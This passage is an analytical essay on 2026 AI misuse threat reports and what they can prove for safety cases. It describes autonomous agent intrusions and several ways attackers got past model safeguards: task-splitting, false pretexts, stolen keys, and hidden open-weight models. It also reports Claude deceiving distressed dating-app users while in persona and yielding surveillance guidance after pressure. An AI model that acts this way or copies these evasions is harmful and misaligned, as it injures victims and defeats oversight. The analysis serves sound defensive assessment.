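The Russian espionage operation is the most extensive cyber case in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The group's AI agents rebuilt malware until security products missed it, researched and registered domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and organised the stolen data. Anthropic reports that the human operators chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions for these workflows.

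Much of the theft concerned Ukraine and drones. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days analysing. It targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

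CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign hit more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic's own figure is looser, because it includes organisations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as those it attacked. Some of them were in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. The count is firmer for one part of the campaign, in which the group took e-mail records from eight or more organisations. A safety case that used the larger figure as a count of victims would overstate what Anthropic found.

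The operators of GTG-10007 probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan, China. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. CyberScoop attributes the operation to the two undergraduates, while Anthropic describes a larger team that shared tools and ran several projects at once. Anthropic calls the work espionage and found that some of the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a government body that ordered the work.

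The Changsha group had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. A lead agent divided the work among many others, which studied the software, proposed weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these proved real, but it does say that the group confirmed, in its own laboratory, several unknown flaws in one major security product.

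The group targeted roughly fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also states that the operators confined their hands-on work to victims inside China. If both statements are accurate, the automated workflows obtained the foreign records without a person working through the intrusion step by step. That would be an important finding about autonomy, but Anthropic doesn't state it, and the two passages may be inconsistent.

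The extortion cases in the same report involve several people Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They used separate tools, but their methods and aims were similar enough for Anthropic to treat them as one operation, GTG-50014. A French-speaking member used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. These credentials, and others collected from a code-sharing site, led to most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person.

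After getting in, an affiliate would often give Claude a general goal, such as finding a victim's customer data, and leave it to study the systems, write scripts and keep trying. One intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers used a breach at a software provider to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic estimates that AI agents did nearly all the work in that intrusion. The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force a payment.

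People found some of the credentials, chose what to aim for and made the threats. The attackers' claims also need to be read with caution. They told an energy company that they could control chargers in its customers' homes, and one affiliate boasted of collecting rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies the affiliate had extorted. Anthropic presents both as claims.

Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the Russian group, the Changsha group or the ShinyHunters affiliates, or how long each had used Claude before losing access. A safety case that relies on detecting misuse quickly would need both facts.

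### The six-hour theft

Two days before Anthropic's report appeared, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy*, which covers activity it tracked in the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the report's main case. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials from other systems in under six hours. They handled errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

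The attacker had originally broken in and supplied the instructions, so the six hours don't cover the whole crime. The account has one advantage over Anthropic's cases: Mandiant traced the campaign, so the evidence doesn't come only from a developer's view of its own model. CyberInsider lists Mandiant's investigations among the report's sources, along with Google's tracking of known actors and detections on Google's own platforms.

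In another case, an alleged Chinese espionage group asked Gemini to help design a system that would carry out the early stages of a break-in by itself. The group had got no further than trying to build it when Google disabled its accounts, SiliconANGLE reports.

### What outsiders could check by late 2026

Anthropic's September report addresses part of the criticism of the company's account of GTG-1002. It names the Russian group's malware and includes indicators of compromise for that group, the ShinyHunters affiliates and three other actors. Depending on the case, these include network addresses, domains and chat group identifiers. The account of the Changsha group has no section of indicators, although its claim about a dozen possible zero-days is among the most striking in the report.

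Indicators let a company search its own records for contact with an attacker's machines. A match supports the claim that the attack took place and may connect it with incidents that other investigators have described, but it does not show whether a person or a model typed the commands. To establish that, an outsider would need the prompts and the model's answers, which Anthropic holds, or traces that the agents left on the victim's systems. The added indicators therefore support claims about harm more than claims about autonomy, which were half of the argument in November 2025.

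Other companies' findings provide some evidence on the other half. Microsoft had already described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests, and Google's six-hour case shows AI agents running a large theft with little supervision. Neither confirms what GTG-1002 did in 2025, but they weaken Tentler's claim that attackers could not get useful work of this kind out of a model.

### How autonomous the attacks became

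The criminal in the August 2025 case worked with one coding agent, and the operators of GTG-1002 approved each main step. By 2026 attackers were running many agents in parallel and saving target lists, passwords and instructions between sessions, so work could resume where it had stopped. Some jobs ran on a schedule without anyone involved. The Changsha group had thirteen agents that collected material from websites this way, and the Russian group had tasks that renewed stolen access and copied victims' files.

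Attackers also seem to have found ways to cope with the model errors that Anthropic admitted in 2025. The Changsha group instructed its agents to supply evidence for the flaws they reported. Another actor had each finding retested before it went into a report, and a third used AI agents to vet findings from different models. Anthropic doesn't say how well these checks worked. Their use suggests that invented results were still a nuisance in 2026, but that attackers could partly handle them with automation.

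On 8 September Google said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. On 10 September Anthropic described operations in which agents worked for hours or days with minimal human input, breaking into several victims' systems and stealing data. The two statements are compatible if "fully autonomous" means that no person chooses the target or judges the result, because people still did both in Anthropic's cases. People also handled the money.

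Google's language became stronger in the autumn. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks, which coordinate AI agents meant for testing a network's defences. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its next report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step, so a risk assessor who looked only at the most autonomous cases would miss some of the worst damage. But automation reduces the effort each attempt takes, which lets attackers pursue victims who would once have been too much trouble. Assessing only the damage in each case might therefore miss an increase in the number of victims.

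### How much skill attackers needed

The best evidence that one person can now do the work of a team comes from a French-speaking political activist, GTG-50029, who attacked European parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Claude helped to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. The activist's agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform. The activist then combined this material with data from older leaks in a search engine that let users look up people linked to the targeted movement by name.

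Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, but its cases are better evidence that such attacks need fewer people. The activist's training is unknown, and the Changsha students were studying a relevant subject. The Russian group, if Anthropic's attribution is right, belonged to a service with long experience of espionage. The French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate fits Anthropic's conclusion better, having made elementary mistakes, such as exposing the address of one of the group's own machines, and still contributed to large breaches. But such mistakes are only a rough guide to skill, since capable programmers can also be careless.

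Anthropic had stronger evidence about beginners in its August 2025 report, which described people with few technical skills who had used Claude to develop ransomware. Anthropic thought this would previously have taken years of training. Learning whether such people had become more successful by 2026 would require comparing attackers of similar experience with and without a model, which case studies chosen for their novelty can't do.

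### How attackers obtained access to the models

Attackers were stealing access to AI services before these cases. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network it called Storm-2139, whose members had used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, altered the services, and resold the access. Microsoft's complaint focused on the production of illicit images. By 2026 hackers were using stolen AI service keys to carry out intrusions.

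The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on such keys. The activist wrote a program to find keys that companies had accidentally published, checked which ones worked, and spread requests across them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliate who had a stolen key used it in attacks, including one that compromised a French retail chain. Anthropic says a stolen key gives a criminal something to sell, computing power that somebody else pays for, and a way to make activity appear to come from the key's owner.

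Some attackers made AI companies their main target. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, had previously broken into hotel booking and financial platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. The actor then stole keys to several companies' models by tricking an AI supplier's automated testing system, and attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. The actor was trying to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed and that the actor did not breach Anthropic's own systems. The failure is reassuring about that one model, but the stolen keys still gave the actor enough computing power to continue the attacks.

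Resellers connect the thieves with other criminals by selling cheap access to models and replacing stolen keys that run out or stop working. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also installed software that stole their Anthropic credentials for resale. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a Chinese group, UNC5673, using a service that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each company would see only part of the group's activity.

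These routes weaken any safety argument that depends on bans or identity checks. A ban hinders an attacker who must pass an identity check to get another account much more than one who has a supply of stolen keys. Banning the account behind a stolen key may also cut off an innocent customer.

Attackers can also run AI models without using the developers' services. Google suspects that UNC6508, an alleged Chinese group, installed open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) inside cloud systems it had broken into. As SiliconANGLE explains, this kept the group's prompts away from the monitoring on commercial services. The cloud customer pays for the computing, and AI developers can't read the conversations or ban an account.

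## Influence operations, fraud, surveillance and weapons software: what the other cases show

OpenAI rates its models for cybersecurity, so the hacking cases could change at least one formal rating. Much of the other misuse in the threat reports has no corresponding rating.

The four companies' safety frameworks concentrate on dangers that could kill thousands of people or do economic damage on a similar scale. Anthropic's August risk report has a threat model for only one kind of misuse, chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and advanced autonomy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a comparable list, plus a threshold added in September 2025 for harmful manipulation,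 which concerns a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. None of these documents has a rating for fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons or distillation.

OpenAI and Anthropic still forbid such activity in their usage policies, and their investigators close accounts over it. But without a threshold, neither company has committed to stronger safeguards at any particular level of harm.

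### Influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale runs from 1 to 6. An operation is in Category 1 if its content stays in one community on one platform, Category 3 if the content spreads through several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 if mainstream media carry it.

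To choose a rating, OpenAI's investigators search the internet for text that a banned user generated, count its views and replies, and look for signs that outsiders shared it. They discount figures that may be misleading. In one case, an X account had 17,000 followers, but somebody had opened it in 2014 under another name, used it for three days and left it inactive until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of a hijacked account, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 2. In another case, OpenAI (2025) counted some 255,000 YouTube views across 50 videos but saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

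The case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whom OpenAI exposed in February 2026, is unusual because investigators could compare the operation's own records with its public traces. The status report on the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, which ChatGPT had refused to plan, named a hashtag. OpenAI searched for it and found few uses. On one YouTube channel no video had more than four views, and the most-viewed image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user also recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them drew more than 300 shares or comments.

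Low reach is less reassuring when an operation aims to silence one person. The same user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and others who filed thousands of false complaints against a critic's X account. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but its investigators found that X had already restricted the account. Such harassment can succeed without any audience, so the Breakout Scale is a poor measure of it.

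Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to the Russian operation behind the sham research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) connects the rating to the fact-checks and official denials that the operation provoked. In May, for example, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that Bolivia's government was about to shut off the water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.

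The Iranian operation reached Category 4. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. Their batches of social media comments drew little response, and OpenAI put them in Category 2.

These figures measure an operation's opportunity to influence people better than its effect on them. An outlet's following is much larger than the readership of most of its articles, and an official denial proves only that officials had noticed a rumour. A few published articles can also decide an operation's rating. In February OpenAI gave low Category 4 ratings to two operations that had little impact on social media, because news sites in Argentina and Africa had published some of their articles.

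The rating also does not measure how much AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They did use it for some forged documents and for scripts for recordings. They also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports are unreliable evidence of what the operation achieved.

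The best evidence on what drives reach comes from another Russian operation. A user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but one model wrote them all at the same time, so the number of followers is a much likelier explanation for the difference in views than the quality of the text.

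In Anthropic's nine influence cases, too, an operation's category did not depend only on how much content it produced. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic still placed the operation in Category 2. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category 4 because a local radio station broadcast its material every day.

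Of the ratings in the four frameworks, such cases might inform only Google's manipulation threshold, and they are weak evidence for it. The threshold concerns how well a model can change minds, but the cases mostly show models translating, drafting and keeping records for people whose success depended on finding a way to reach an audience. OpenAI dropped its own persuasion rating in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk by other means, including investigations of misuse, so its threat reports have replaced a formal rating for this harm.

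OpenAI also publishes some operations that had little reach. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no meaningful spread to a wider audience but considered the case significant because of its target.

### Fraud

OpenAI divides a typical scam into making contact, stirring up emotion and taking the money. In the Cambodian romance scam, paid advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It sent them to Telegram, where workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks". The scammers also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing each victim and an estimate of the last large sum they could extract from him.

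The scammers behind the fake law firms used ChatGPT to make a false bar association membership card, but most often they used it to translate messages. A request to put a polite letter into American English gives a classifier very little information about the sender.

Anthropic's largest fraud case involved a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 Claude-run personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or about 94 per person if 25,000 is close to the true number. The studio also hired real people for video calls and other checks that might have exposed the personas.

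The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, in which the user knowingly chats with an invented character. They told the personas never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for video calls, but a role-playing game could have similar rules. The evidence of fraud was outside the conversations, in the advertisements that promised real people and in the coins that users had to buy to keep chatting. The studio used other companies' models for other jobs, such as suggesting replies for its human workers and making profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the business.

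In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. This is a failure of the model as well as a limit on what it could see, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it.

A developer that tested its safeguards on one conversation at a time could report very few failures and still miss the whole scheme. The accounts offered better clues, because the studio obtained access through Chinese resellers and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts by looking for the resale networks. Anthropic does not report how much money the users lost. Even a reliable figure would not change any formal rating, since none of the four frameworks rates fraud.

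### Surveillance

In Mali, one Claude subscriber did much of the engineering for a national surveillance system. Anthropic believes this person was an independent consultant in Bamako working with the state intelligence service. The consultant designed the system to cover roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the part that writes the dossiers no longer requires a warrant.

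Anthropic banned the account, which ended the consultant's design work with Claude. The surveillance system stayed in place because it runs on local computers with a locally installed model. A ban immediately cuts off help to people who depend on a model for every message, but it doesn't take away software they have already built with it. An argument that counts quick bans as a safeguard needs to allow for this difference.

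Claude's refusals were also uneven. A user linked to China's security apparatus asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent, and Claude refused. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the findings in new safeguards and model training.

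A high refusal rate can hide the same problem. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor building tools to spy on people inside Iran. The safeguards worked less well when the actor split the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks, and the actor ended up with programs that record keystrokes and steal passwords.

OpenAI and Anthropic both found Chinese security personnel working against the same dissident account on X, "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher". The user in OpenAI's case described efforts to harass the account's owner, while a unit in one of Anthropic's cases monitored the account's posts. Each finding makes the other more credible, though together they don't show that the same unit was responsible.

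No framework rates surveillance, and a capability threshold might be a poor way to rate it. The consultant in Mali mostly needed competent programming, which developers advertise as a benefit. The danger came from the customer and the lack of legal controls, so an assessor would learn more from a threat model of state buyers and their contractors than from another test of programming skill.

### Conventional weapons

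Of Anthropic's six weapons cases, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance and control software. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them separate jobs in writing, research and review.

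The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. Its members hid the purpose of the software and split the work across sessions so that none showed the whole project. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The hardware may have been the problem, so it is unclear whether Claude's work was at fault. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

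A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not consider the team a state body and could not verify its claims of government funding. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic mentions no blocked requests in its description of this case.

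The people in these cases already had relevant expertise and equipment, so the cases are evidence that Claude can speed up a weapons project but provide little information about whether a beginner could start one. They also contradict any assumption that skilled groups have no use for a commercial model.

Anthropic has since launched classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. It also says it used the investigations to improve its safeguards, but it does not say which cases, if any, led to the classifiers or how well they perform. The classifiers may be least effective against purchasing. In the second Russian case, a procurement manager trying to get around European export controls asked for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents, and each request looked routine.

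Alongside the report, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do, developed evaluations for two kinds of military work: locating people from fragments of information, and weapons engineering, such as designing drones that can strike a moving target. Anthropic reports that models are making consistent progress on these simulated tasks.

The evaluations could become the basis of a formal rating. They measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, which a case study can't, while the cases show that people want to use that ability. But a company also has to decide what score would indicate too much danger and how it would respond if a model reached it. The frameworks set such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and some also set them for nuclear weapons, but none set them for rockets or armed drones.

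### Distillation and copied models

Anthropic attributes recent distillation campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies. In the largest, by Alibaba, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning, saved the transcripts and used them to train the company's Qwen models.

Some of these companies also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer didn't know the request had gone to Claude, and an identity check on the account holder would not have revealed who was asking.

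A copied model lacks the original's safeguards because most of them are not part of the original's answers. Classifiers run on the developer's computers, and the developer's staff ban accounts and check identities. A rival that trains a model on Claude's answers gets none of this. The model could learn some of Claude's refusals if they appeared in the transcripts, but the rival can choose questions that Claude will answer and discard any refusals. The rival may add its own safeguards, which may be stronger or weaker than Anthropic's.

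Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges a rival copied to train it contain little about those fields, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise this danger and gives no figure for the size of the effect. The mechanism is plausible, though, since a model that reasons better about software will probably reason better about other technical problems.

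Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, limits what a claim about safeguards can cover. If a developer argues that a release is safe because its classifiers block nearly all help with biological weapons, the claim may be true of everyone who uses the developer's service but leave out people who use a rival's distilled model. To include them, the developer would have to estimate how much ability the rival's model gained from distillation, how much the rival could have achieved without it, and what protections the rival added. No framework rates distillation as a harm in itself, but it could affect a biological or cyber rating that depends on the original model's safeguards.

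Strong safeguards can still make extraction harder. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese company, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. They then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. An assessment of Fable alone would count this as a success, but the researchers then collected their training data from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that data.

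## What a misuse case can prove about capability, safeguards and risk

Zhipu's failure to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities is evidence that Fable's safeguards held against one determined group. It doesn't show how many other groups tried, or whether any succeeded without Anthropic noticing. Most evidence from misuse cases has this limit. A confirmed case can disprove a claim that something never happens, but a developer can't learn from it how often it happens.

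### Claims about what the model can do

Google DeepMind describes two forms of safety case for misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to help cause the harm. If the model has the skill, the developer must instead argue that safeguards keep malicious users from exploiting it. One confirmed instance of misuse can refute an inability case by showing that the model has the skill.

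The case has to match the claim, though. The French-speaking activist's WordPress exploit, which Claude helped to develop, refutes a claim that the models involved can't help anyone exploit an unknown flaw, but not a claim that they can't exploit one unaided, because a person directed the work. The difference can matter for a formal rating, since one route to OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity requires a model to build working exploits for many well-defended systems "without human intervention" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

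A misuse case cannot refute a claim that a particular product lacks a capability if nobody knows which model was involved. For example, Google found an exploit for an administration tool's login step, but the model involved is unknown.

### Claims about safeguards

A single successful bypass can undermine claims more modest than "this is always blocked". *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) describes how an actor got past Gemini's refusal by posing as a contestant in a hacking competition, then used the same pretext for several weeks to get help with phishing, exploiting flaws and developing tools to control hacked web servers. A safety case that assumed every bypass requires new effort from an attacker would therefore need correcting. But this example involves only one actor, so it can't be used to estimate how many others used the trick.

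Developers often cite the attempts they blocked. These are evidence that a safeguard works only if the developer would also have seen the attempts that got through. Suppose a company's classifier is its only means of spotting malicious requests, and users send 1,000 of them. Whether the classifier blocks 900 or 300, the company's records will contain only the malicious requests it blocked, so it will appear to have stopped them all.

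A developer could estimate what share of malicious requests its classifier blocks by finding misuse in a separate way. If outside investigators identify 50 malicious requests and the classifier blocked 45 of them, its true rate is probably near 90%. If it blocked 15, the rate is probably near 30%. The method fails if outsiders tend to find the same crude requests that the classifier catches. Anthropic identified at least one operation, the one behind the Central African radio broadcasts, after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. For every such case, a developer could check what its own detectors had recorded before the tip arrived.

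In October 2025 Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company's safeguards "worked as intended" once requests became clearly malicious, according to the television station WPTV. OpenAI's threat report partly supports this, because the models refused direct requests for exploits and for programs that record keystrokes. But the Russian-speaking criminals in the same report got harmless-looking pieces of code instead, and Nimmo and colleagues could not verify what they did with the pieces elsewhere. So although the refusals are good evidence that the safeguards work on explicit requests, they are weak evidence that the criminals went without help.

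Tests have an advantage over misuse records because testers know how many attempts they made. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards across many questions in a prohibited field. Where the testers found none, FAR.AI gives a statistical lower bound on the cost rather than treating the model as unbreakable. In general, if 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below 1%. A developer can't make that calculation from banned accounts, because nobody knows how many attempts went unseen. Records of misuse are still useful to testers, who can copy tricks they hadn't thought of.

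### Claims about threat actors and their methods

Case studies are strongest as evidence of what a threat model should include, because it needs to cover any serious route to harm that somebody has already taken. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Anthropic's 2025 cases to argue that in less than a year the threat changed from AI that assists individuals to autonomous agents that carry out multi-stage attacks. Two cases are enough to add autonomous attacks to a threat model, but the model should also keep assisted attackers, since many attackers still use AI only for small tasks.

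Anthropic went further in September 2026 and advised readers to assume that any motivated actor has the capabilities described in its report. That is a sensible assumption for someone defending a network, but it goes beyond the evidence as a description of attackers, because a report on the most notable operations will leave out most of the motivated people who tried and failed.

### Claims about remaining risk

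Nobody can estimate the risk from the number of published misuse cases alone. Ten published cases could come from 20 successful attacks if the developer detects and publishes half of them, or from 1,000 if it detects and publishes one in a hundred.

Even a reliable count of misuse cases would be hard to interpret without a measure of how much the models were used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines this problem with self-driving cars in California. A public database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, with none in 57% of months, while deployment grew roughly a hundredfold. The incident record mostly reflected this growth, so it was weak evidence of whether each car had become more dangerous. Car companies can report miles driven, and AI developers could publish a similar figure with their cases, such as the hours that agents had run on each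 model.

In OpenAI's October 2025 report, Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. The estimate depends on how well OpenAI can recognise scammers. If OpenAI missed half of their use and did not adjust for it, an estimated ratio of three would really be one and a half.

### The missing comparison in judgements of uplift

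To measure uplift, a developer has to compare what an actor did with a model to what the same actor would have done without it, but can observe only the first. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that safety evaluations rarely measure uplift against conventional tools either. Researchers could run an experiment in which similar people attempt a safe stand-in task, half of them with the model, whereas threat investigators see only people who used the model.

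Attackers who don't use AI are also becoming hard to find. Google's researchers now assume that all threat actors use it in some capacity (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Investigators can instead compare today's attackers with those of 2022, but defences, targets and criminal tools have also changed since then.

A refusal occasionally gives some evidence of what happens without the model. Chinese police apparently went ahead with their campaign against the Japanese prime minister after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, so they did not need ChatGPT for the planning. The campaign might have been more effective with ChatGPT's help, but we can't tell from this case.

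Of Anthropic's three measures of uplift, the three-hour cloud intrusion illustrates speed and the activist's 42 targets illustrate scale. The third, depth, is less clearly defined but seems to cover how thoroughly attackers can understand and exploit a target. Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced states and individuals. This conclusion rests on the investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Their experience makes them well placed to judge this, but they did not measure it.

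OpenAI used a different test in October 2025. Nimmo and colleagues found no evidence that the Russian-speaking criminals had gained new capabilities they could not have got from public resources. The researchers thought a Chinese-speaking phishing group was mainly looking for "incremental efficiency" in work it already did.

The two tests can give different answers about the same attacker and both be correct. An attacker might need 200 hours to break into a company using published methods, but only 20 with a model's help. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that attacker could go from 10 victims to 100. There is no uplift by OpenAI's test, because every method was already public, but a great deal by Anthropic's.

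*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these effects. Volume uplift means more attacks, efficacy uplift means a better chance that each one succeeds, and target uplift means the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. The imaginary attacker has gained only volume, but ninety extra companies have still lost their data, so a safety case that relied on the absence of new methods would leave out most of the harm.

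### Whether the developers disagree

Google has revised its assessment most often. In January 2025, it found that Gemini helped hackers work faster but did not enable new attacks (Lazzaro, 2025, *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet*). In November, Joyce wrote that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity gains and were trying out new kinds of malware in live operations. In February 2026, Google still saw no breakthrough capabilities among state-backed attackers. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an "industrial-scale" use of AI and called models "expert-level force multipliers" for finding and exploiting flaws, but it still saw no breakthrough in influence operations.

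Google reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's in September, which Townsend (2026) summed up in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. At that point, Google had not yet observed fully autonomous attack pipelines against real targets. Ten weeks later, it announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". That post also promotes a Google security product, so its slogan deserves less weight than the cases. But the shifts in assessment over the two years broadly follow new evidence, such as malware that queried a model during live attacks, the login exploit and the six-hour theft of credentials.

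Anthropic's view began moving in the same direction earlier. In August 2025 it described beginners who had built ransomware. Three months later it reported a largely autonomous state campaign, and the following August it found such methods in every class of actor.

Flossman said in October 2025 that every case OpenAI had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". OpenAI's narrower reports from June to October 2026 contain no newer overall assessment of hacking to compare with Anthropic's.

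The two companies agree on one important fact. Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique, and it considers the economics of the attacks to be what is new. Much of the companies' apparent disagreement is therefore about whether cheaper attacks count as uplift.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to differ over how much work AI saves. The 11 months between their two verdicts explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic published its extortion case two months before OpenAI described the gains as incremental. The companies were also watching different behaviour. In OpenAI's main malware case, the criminals used ChatGPT to write and repair code but not to run their tools. In several of Anthropic's cases, Claude ran commands inside victims' networks. Investigators can't determine the size of the saving from threat reports, but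 they could measure it by timing people of similar skill on the same practice network, with and without an AI agent.

All four companies signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter urging a global surge in defensive work, so they evidently agree that the danger deserves a large response. Many others signed it too, including firms that sell security products, and signing did not commit anyone to a particular measure of uplift.

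The choice of measure affects formal ratings. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do without specifying a comparison. So OpenAI's finding that criminals could have got the same help elsewhere would not, on its own, keep a model below OpenAI's threshold, though a similar finding by Google would be directly relevant to whether a model reaches Google's threshold.

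### When a developer finds no misuse

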